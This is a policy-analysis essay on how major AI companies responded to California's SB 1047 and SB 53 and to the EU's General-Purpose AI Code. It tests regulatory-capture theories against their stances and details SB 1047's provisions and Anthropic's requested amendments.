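# How OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI responded to SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU General-Purpose AI Code

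## The companies, the three sets of rules and the question

Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California and officials in the European Union produced three sets of safety rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties and liability on those companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law about transparency. The EU published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Although the three sets of rules have many similar provisions, the companies disagreed about them, and some backed one set after resisting another.

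Such a company is usually called a frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. SB 53 defines the term in law based on the computing power used in training, but most people use it loosely.

### The companies

Frontier developers differ in whether they publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access. A developer cannot recall weights it has released, so a duty to shut a model down or answer for altered copies is a greater burden for it than for a closed developer. Publishing weights does not by itself make a model fully open source. The standard definition of open source also requires an account of the training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered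 in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the required account. In the same survey, the four highest-ranked models on a leading index in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It sells subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and charges software developers to use its models. According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), Microsoft holds 27% of the company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the board. This arrangement dates from a restructuring in October 2025. The company filed for a public listing in June 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Its main models are closed, but in August 2025 it released an open-weight family, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face presented in *Welcome GPT OSS, the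 new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025).

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It sells its Claude models largely to businesses and programmers and has not released any of their weights. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026).

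Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, funds its AI work largely with revenue from advertising and cloud computing. It sells the closed Gemini models and, since February 2024, has also released Gemma, a family of smaller open-weight models. Anthropic's prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, describes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A rule that hurt Anthropic would therefore cost Google money as a shareholder, even if it helped Google compete.

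Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and depends on advertising for its revenue. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it. Through 2024 and most of 2025, it was the best-known American champion of open weights, with its Llama models. In April 2026, it announced the first of a new family of models in *Introducing Muse Spark*. It released no weights for the new family until August, when it released those of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. The weights of a large model followed in October, with Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Chan (2026) wrote in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not taken the same approach, and that Meta had struggled to keep up with them.

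Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. The company released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and, in August 2025, those of Grok 2.5, which newer models had already replaced. It merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI that July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. It was still called xAI during the disputes of 2024 and 2025. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, but Musk keeps 84% of the votes, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*. For most purposes, his position is hard to distinguish from the company's.

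### The three sets of rules

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. It would have imposed legal requirements on developers of very large models and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those who broke them. The legislature passed it at the end of August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so it never took effect.

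Wiener also wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should proceed, and the new bill's approach came from their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes that approach as one in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and government bodies gain the means to check their claims. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Carnegie report considers it a critical first step. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

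Unlike the two California bills, the Code, which independent experts drafted, applies only to companies that choose to sign it. The EU's AI Act, however, is binding law, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. The chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every provider, while the third, on safety and security, concerns only the few with the most advanced models. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

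### Basic terms

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common estimate for a language model takes the number of parameters (another word for weights), multiplies it by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and multiplies the result by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

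6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which EU law presumes that a model warrants the stricter duties, and below the 10²⁶ threshold in the two California bills. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has used the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute.

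SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The AI Act's term, systemic risk, is wider and vaguer. It covers large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

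A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing these risks. It usually names dangerous capabilities to test for and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google, Meta and xAI had all published theirs by the time Newsom signed SB 53. A law that requires a framework therefore requires something all five companies already had in some form, although a legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary policy.

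Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. A company may favor it because it wants one national standard or because it wants to get rid of the state standard, and these motives are hard to tell apart until the federal law is written. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law at least matches the standards Anthropic has proposed, according to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. OpenAI now describes state laws as a bridge to an eventual national standard. Federal officials have also begun to examine AI models. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, was the first American frontier model to go through a government review before its public release, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

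Harmonization is milder. It means treating compliance with one government's rules as compliance with another's, or aligning the rules so that the same work satisfies both. State law survives, but its effect depends heavily on whose rules become the common standard. If California accepted compliance with weaker rules, it would lower its requirements without repealing anything.

### How a company takes a position

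California's legislature records who supports and who opposes each bill, and "support if amended" is one of the recognized positions. Anthropic took this position on SB 1047 in July 2024. A "support if amended" letter is good evidence of what a company wants changed but poor evidence that it supports the bill, because the company can ask for changes that would remove most of the bill. What the company does after lawmakers have made the changes is better evidence of its support.

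A letter of opposition is easier to interpret. The company publicly takes an unpopular position and gives reasons that others can check against the bill's text, though these may not be all of its reasons. A company gives up the most by endorsing a bill when its rivals oppose the bill and the outcome is uncertain. If the bill is about to pass anyway, or requires only what the company already does, endorsing it earns goodwill and the company gives up little.

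Signing the Code commits a company to certain conduct, unlike writing a letter to a legislator. But it is weak evidence that the company likes the AI Act, which applies whether or not the company signs. A company that detests the Act might still sign because the Code is the easiest way to comply. xAI signed only part of the Code, but it must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means".

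Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because a company may be indifferent, divided, or content to let others argue for it. Those others are often trade associations, which lobby on behalf of all their members and seldom reveal which members asked for what. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but that does not show that every technology company among its members opposed them. A chief executive's post is also not the same as a letter from the company, although the difference is small in Musk's case.

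Statements of principle are the least useful evidence of a company's position on regulation, because two companies with different records on regulation can share a principle and each can use it to justify the policy that suits its products. When OpenAI filed for its listing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AI should be broadly distributed rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments, as Business Today reported. Two months later, Zuckerberg published an essay with much the same warning. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) noted that he also called for lower barriers to open models, the kind that Meta was releasing that day.

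### The question

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI responded differently to three sets of rules that had much in common. Many critics say that large companies support such rules because they can afford lawyers and safety staff and small companies can't, so rules that burden both give large companies an advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to a company's own advantage. Companies that rejected the rules have been accused of resisting any rule that might burden them.

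Both charges are about motive, which outsiders can rarely observe. Market position, meaning how a company compares with its rivals in revenue, users, business customers and model quality, is easier to observe. If companies back regulation to burden their competitors, strong companies should support it, weak ones should oppose it, and a company whose market position changes should tend to change its stance. The question is whether these companies' stances follow that pattern.

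### Timeline, February 2024 to December 2026

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 23 July 2024: Anthropic sends a "support if amended" letter on SB 1047.
- 21 August 2024: OpenAI opposes SB 1047; Anthropic writes that the amended bill's benefits probably outweigh its costs.
- 26 August 2024: Musk says that California should probably pass SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
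- 17 June 2025: Newsom's expert group publishes its final report.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- 9 July 2025: Wiener expands SB 53 into a transparency bill for frontier developers.
- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes the Code.
- 11 July 2025: OpenAI says that it will sign the Code; Anthropic and Google follow later in the month.
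- 18 July 2025: Meta says that it will not sign.
- 31 July 2025: xAI says that it will sign the safety chapter only.
- 12 August 2025: OpenAI asks Newsom to harmonize California's rules with federal and EU ones.
- 8 September 2025: Anthropic endorses SB 53.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law.
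- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- February 2026: SpaceX and xAI merge.
- June 2026: SpaceX goes public, and OpenAI files to do so.
- July 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after a federal review.
- 10 August 2026: Meta releases the open-weight Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg publishes his essay.
- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for "pacing" frontier development.
- 15 October 2026: Meta releases the weights of Muse Spark Open.
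- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading.

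## What a capture account predicts

Both charges against the companies are capture accounts, which hold that companies shape the rules to serve their own commercial interest. In the barrier version, strong companies support rules because the rules burden their rivals more. In the weakening version, companies work to dilute, delay or displace rules that would bind them. Critics of the AI companies often use both versions at once, and can then attribute any position to capture by treating support for a bill as building a barrier and opposition as weakening the rules. A fair test requires separating the two versions and stating in advance how companies would act if each were true.

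### Regulation that an industry wants

The barrier version goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for its benefit. An industry could ask the state for money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Money draws in new companies that take a share of it, whereas control over entry keeps them out, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek that control. One of his examples was the federal regulator of American airlines, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the regulator was created in 1938.

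He also tested the idea on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had reason to want low limits. Stigler compared the limits across 48 states. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so trucks were less of a threat) and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half the variation between states. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

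In his account, such rules survive because each voter loses too little to have a reason to learn about them, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A ProMarket essay on its fiftieth anniversary listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gave Stigler's most famous line as the main example. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large companies. Established drug makers can more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective than small ones can, and many small American banks closed under the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms.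 If Peltzman is right, an AI safety rule could be worth having even if it is proven to help the market leaders.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. They modeled an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. Unlike selling below cost to bankrupt a rival, raising rivals' costs requires no early losses, and it can be profitable even if every rival stays in business. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

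In their model, the dominant firm profits if

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × η)]

where ΔAC is the increase in its own average cost, ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and s is the dominant firm's share of the market. The other two terms are elasticities: ε measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and η how sharply the small firms change their output when it does. If the dominant firm has half the market and the elasticities are equal, the bracket comes to 3. The rule must then raise the small firms' marginal cost by more than three times as much as it raises the dominant firm's average cost. A somewhat heavier burden on rivals is therefore not enough.

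The same reasoning gives a simpler condition for any single company. Let g_i be the profit that company i diverts from rivals whose costs rise, and c_i its own cost of complying beyond what it already does. The company gains from the rule when

g_i > c_i

Suppose a rule requires a safety framework, testing and an annual audit, and this work costs the same for companies of any size. The numbers in this example are invented.

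| | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Annual cost of the required work | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 4% |
| Amount the company already spends on such work | $15 million | $2 million |
| Extra cost (c) | $5 million | $18 million |

Relative to revenue, the required work costs the smaller company twenty times as much, but the larger company gains only if its added profit, g, exceeds its own $5 million compliance cost. Suppose the smaller company drops a product to pay for compliance and loses $30 million in annual sales. If the larger company picks up a third of those sales and keeps 40% of the added revenue as profit, g is $4 million and the rule leaves it $1 million worse off. If it picks up half, g is $6 million and it is $1 million better off. If lawmakers exempt the smaller company, g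 is zero and the larger company loses the full $5 million.

The example uses a fixed cost, but the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. Unlike a variable cost, an annual audit costs the same however many customers a company serves, so it gives the smaller company no immediate reason to raise its prices or sell less. The larger company gains only if the smaller one leaves the market, never enters it, or cuts something that customers value. A company that lobbies for such a rule pays the whole cost of its lobbying but shares the gain with every other large company, including any that publicly opposed the rule.

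### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators how to avoid needless costs. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the stores are shut. The Baptists supply a public justification that the bootleggers could not offer themselves.

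The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors limited government, has applied the idea to AI, with safety concerns as the moral case and incumbent companies as the beneficiaries. David Sacks made the same kind of charge against Anthropic. The idea treats bootleggers and moral campaigners as separate groups, so it fits less well when one AI company could both fear its own technology and profit from the rules it proposes.

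Yandle also observed that firms seek rules that fit the way they already produce, which bears more directly on the companies' choices. He cited the weavers of thirteenth-century London, who obtained a provision in Magna Carta that all cloth in the realm be made to the London standard, so only weavers elsewhere had to change.

### Capture that weakens rules

The theory so far concerns companies that want regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that in much of what people had called capture in recent decades, companies had instead worked to weaken rules or their enforcement, which they named corrosive capture. One of their examples is federal preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

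They also suggested a reason to expect capture to reduce regulation more often than it creates barriers. Companies can easily unite behind a demand for less regulation because it lowers costs for all of them, but they have trouble agreeing to ask for a barrier because it benefits some of them at the expense of others.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest by the industry's own intent and action. To establish it, a critic must offer an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the change and plausibly caused part of it. Motive alone does not meet this standard, and neither does the fact that a company benefits, since almost every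 rule benefits somebody.

Carpenter and Moss discuss a case that resembles the argument over AI. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that once large firms had complied with federal limits on cotton dust in the workplace, they stopped asking for changes to the limits. He presumed that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss replied that inertia, the difficulty of changing American law or broad public support for the limits might also explain why the firms stopped asking.

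Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, uses the term more narrowly, to mean companies' subversion of the agencies that regulate them. He excludes laws that a legislature intended to serve private interests from the start. His definition would exclude most of the conduct at issue in California, because it concerned bills still before the legislature. Carpenter and Moss include influence on both legislatures and agencies.

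### Research on the AI industry

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to capture because innovation is rapid, regulators know less than the companies do, and resources are concentrated in a few hands. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the barrier version of the capture account. In recent decades, technology companies have seldom lobbied for new regulatory barriers against competitors, although they have often turned existing regulation to their advantage.

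For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews about industry influence on AI policy. They spoke with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024, around the time that Wiener introduced SB 1047. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, though most did not think that American AI policy had yet been captured. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13.

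Experts discussed using policy to affect competition in only three of the interviews, and in two of those they doubted that it mattered. One expert said that AI companies were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not yet succeeded commercially. That reason largely no longer applies, now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly and OpenAI has filed for a listing. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This objection holds up better, because the price of an audit is unlikely to keep out a company that can pay for such a run.

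The experts also disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another thought large companies might back rules for political advantage while a competitor was doing something unpopular. A former congressional staffer suggested that companies want their existing practices written into law, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. The experts gave these opinions before any of the three sets of rules was final, and the opinions cannot establish which motive moved a particular company. Citing press reports, Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

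In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to the funding of research, and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters and 25 from their own collection. They counted 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or strained interpretation of existing law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications. Nearly all of this fits the weakening version of the capture account.

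But the numbers are a rough guide. Before discussing their differences, each article's two coders had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The Reuters articles came from three periods around international AI summits, which leave out the summer of 2024, when California was debating SB 1047. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

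Written comments to federal agencies offer a more limited but more systematic record. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In one theory of capture, companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They limit the finding to public comments. A company that gets its way in private meetings would not need to cite much evidence in its public comments.

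Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting of the EU Code. They concluded that large technology companies had lobbied to weaken it and had structural advantages from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reported that the groups named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI as having had privileged access, in a process with 13 expert chairs and more than 1,000 participants. These companies have very different standing in AI, as the weakening version of the capture account predicts. However, access doesn't show that their lobbying succeeded, and the groups began with a settled view of the industry. A later academic study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, summarized in CircleID's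 *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, raised the related worry that EU policy gives large technology companies a growing part in implementing the rules meant to govern them.

### Five predictions

In the predictions below, a leader is a company with a strong market position when it takes its stance, and a follower is one with a weak position.

1. **Leaders support the rules and followers oppose them.** A leader is more likely to do the required work already and to pick up the customers that followers lose. This applies only to followers that the rule covers. A follower that is exempt should be glad to see its larger rivals regulated.

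2. **Companies that support the rules resist exemptions for small companies.** An exemption takes away the supporter's gain and leaves it with the cost. Stigler's work suggests a complication, however, because small firms have more weight in politics than they have in the market. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. A leader might therefore accept an exemption it dislikes because the legislature would insist on one. If it proposes the exemption itself, that is stronger evidence against the barrier version.

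3. **Companies favor rules that match their existing practice.** Such rules make c_i small or zero. The prediction covers the details of a rule as well as its general approach, so a company should ask lawmakers to replace requirements it does not meet with ones it does.

4. **A company's stance moves when its rank moves.** A company that rises should become friendlier to rules that burden its rivals, and one that falls should become more hostile. The change in stance should follow the change in rank. Yandle described how a company's interest in regulation can shift in this way: new technology gave the telephone company AT&T better opportunities in markets that regulation closed to it, and its protected monopoly became less valuable.

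5. **On the weakening version, large companies of every rank seek softer rules or a friendlier government.** They may ask for narrower definitions, later deadlines, voluntary commitments in place of legal duties, preemption by a weaker federal law, or harmonization with a more lenient government's rules.

The first, second and fourth predictions test the barrier version. The third fits both versions, because a company can weaken a rule by having it cut down to what the company already does. The versions differ most clearly on how a leading company should respond to a strict rule. Under the barrier version, it should welcome the rule if its rivals would suffer more, while under the weakening version it should try to soften the rule anyway. A leading company that bargains a bill down and then endorses it gives some support to both versions, so the order of events and the substance of the changes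 matter more than the final endorsement.

### Other explanations for the same behavior

Companies might behave in these ways for reasons that have little to do with rivals. The simplest is that their leaders mean what they say about risk. In that case, a company would support safety rules if its leaders believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and oppose them if they think the danger is exaggerated, whatever its rank among competitors.

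Belief also affects the cost of complying. A company that fears catastrophe hires safety staff and writes a safety framework early, so a later law that requires a framework costs it little. If it supports that law, either sincere belief or capture could explain why. The same difficulty arises with much of the draft Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found precedents for the majority of the draft's safety and security measures in the documents of at least five companies. A company that backed such measures may have been protecting its position, acting on its convictions or agreeing to continue what it already did.

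Opposing exemptions for small companies is also inconclusive evidence of capture, because someone who sincerely fears a dangerous model has reason to fear it from a small company too. Stronger evidence against capture would be a company supporting a rule that requires much more than it already does, or continuing to support strict rules after its market position has collapsed.

Releasing open-weight models gives a company a reason to oppose some rules regardless of its market position. SB 1047, as quoted in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), would have required developers to take reasonable care that "covered models and covered model derivatives" did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm. Responsibility for derivatives, which include altered copies, would have fallen hardest on developers of open-weight models. If such a developer is also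 behind its rivals, its opposition fits the barrier version equally well. Telling the two explanations apart would require a rule that places no special burden on open weights. The company should object less to that rule if its release policy is the cause, but continue to object if its weak market position is.

Copyright exposure applies mainly in Europe. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to make copyright-related disclosures about their training data. A company that expects lawsuits over that data has reason to avoid further commitments on copyright, whether it leads the market or trails it. It might well refuse the whole Code for this reason, but a follower worried about the cost of compliance might refuse it too. The Code's separate chapters allow a finer comparison. A company worried mainly about copyright should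 object most to the copyright chapter, while one that fears the cost of testing its models should object most to the safety and security chapter.

Governments also affect companies in ways unrelated to the cost of any one rule. Companies sell to public agencies, defend themselves in court and need officials' approval for mergers and share sales. A company might therefore endorse a popular bill to improve its standing, or oppose a state law because the federal administration dislikes state laws. Its stance should then change after an election, an investigation or a lawsuit, even if its revenue and model quality stay the same.

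A company that asks Washington to override state AI laws may want softer rules, as the weakening version of the capture account predicts, or it may want to be on good terms with an administration that has already decided to override those laws. The provisions it asks for in the federal law are better evidence of its motive than the request itself. If it proposes federal duties as strict as the state ones, it has given up most of what a company would hope to gain by weakening the rules.

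## SB 1047 in 2024: OpenAI opposes, Anthropic bargains, Musk supports

SB 1047 was the first of the three sets of rules to divide the companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for fifteen changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill was probably worth having. Musk supported it in the last week of the legislative session.

### What the bill required

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent critical harm, which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

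The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to promptly shut down every copy the developer controlled, and adopt a safety and security protocol. The protocol was a safety framework whose contents were partly set by law. It had to describe the developer's tests, the conditions for a shutdown, and the risk that someone would alter the model after training. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full version on request.

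Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. The bill also required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours.

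The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work.

The bill also protected employees who reported violations or dangerous models to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traced the expansion of these protections to a committee recommendation in June, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had asked for them in an open letter. Existing law mostly protected people who reported illegal conduct, and much of what worried the employees was legal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, said that Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model in 2022 without the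 approval that internal safety rules required. He said the bill would have prevented this or led someone to report it.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, a fiftieth of the $500 million in damage that counted as critical harm. The larger threat was that the attorney general could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, and ask a court to order a company to stop.

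Some requirements were stricter in earlier drafts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed a June version that required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text required reasonable care instead. The June version would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to review developers' certifications, accredit auditors, issue guidance, charge fees and revise the compute threshold. The committee still considered the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

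### Anthropic's July letter

Anthropic (2024) set out its conditions for supporting the bill in a "support if amended" letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It agreed with what it called the bill's safety core: a developer should have a plan for catastrophic risks, be honest with the public about the plan, and have an incentive to make it work. It also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

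Anthropic's main objection was that the bill would have let the state sue a company for large penalties before any harm had occurred, if the company's safety protocol fell short of the required standard. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what that standard should be. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building such models might require precautions that were costly and did not work.

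It proposed deterrence instead, which would have worked in three steps:

1. Each developer of a covered model writes and publishes a protocol, and decides for itself what goes into it.
2. The state may act before a catastrophe only if the developer fails to write, publish or follow a protocol, makes false statements about it, or creates an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. If a catastrophe occurs and a poor protocol materially contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

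The last step would have made the proposal effective. Anthropic contrasted AI models with laptops. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court would blame its maker, who could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable steps against them.

Deterrence has a limit when the harm is a catastrophe. A state that found a published protocol weak could do little about it until people had died, unless the danger was already imminent. A company that thinks a catastrophe impossible also has little reason to fear being liable for one, and its lack of precautions would endanger everyone else too. Anthropic thought its approach should appeal to such skeptics, who could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril".

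The same argument supported removing the Frontier Model Division, since a state that no longer judged the contents of protocols would not need an office to set standards for them. Anthropic also warned that the office's broad, vague mandate could lead it to harm startups and independent developers as well as large companies.

### What Anthropic got

Senator Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. He said the changes did not reflect everything Anthropic had requested, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The table compares Anthropic's six major and nine minor requests with the final text.

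| Anthropic's request | Met? | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly | Penalties for developers' safety violations required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek a court order over any violation |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes | Courts would also consider whether the company followed it and how it compared with other developers' protocols |
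| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the threshold | Partly | The Government Operations Agency took over some powers and could update the compute threshold; a Board of Frontier Models would approve its regulations |
| Remove the duty to sell computing power and model access at uniform public prices | Yes | The section is gone |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | No | The checks remain |
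| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | No | Employees could report any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law |
| Expect less precise and repeatable tests | No | Records had to let others repeat the tests, where reasonably possible |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model early | Yes | Duties before release did not apply to reasonable evaluation |
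| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Yes | An officer signs the statement, with no mention of perjury |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations, and the catch-all category of harm | No | The catch-all remains; an exception covers conflicts with federal contracts |
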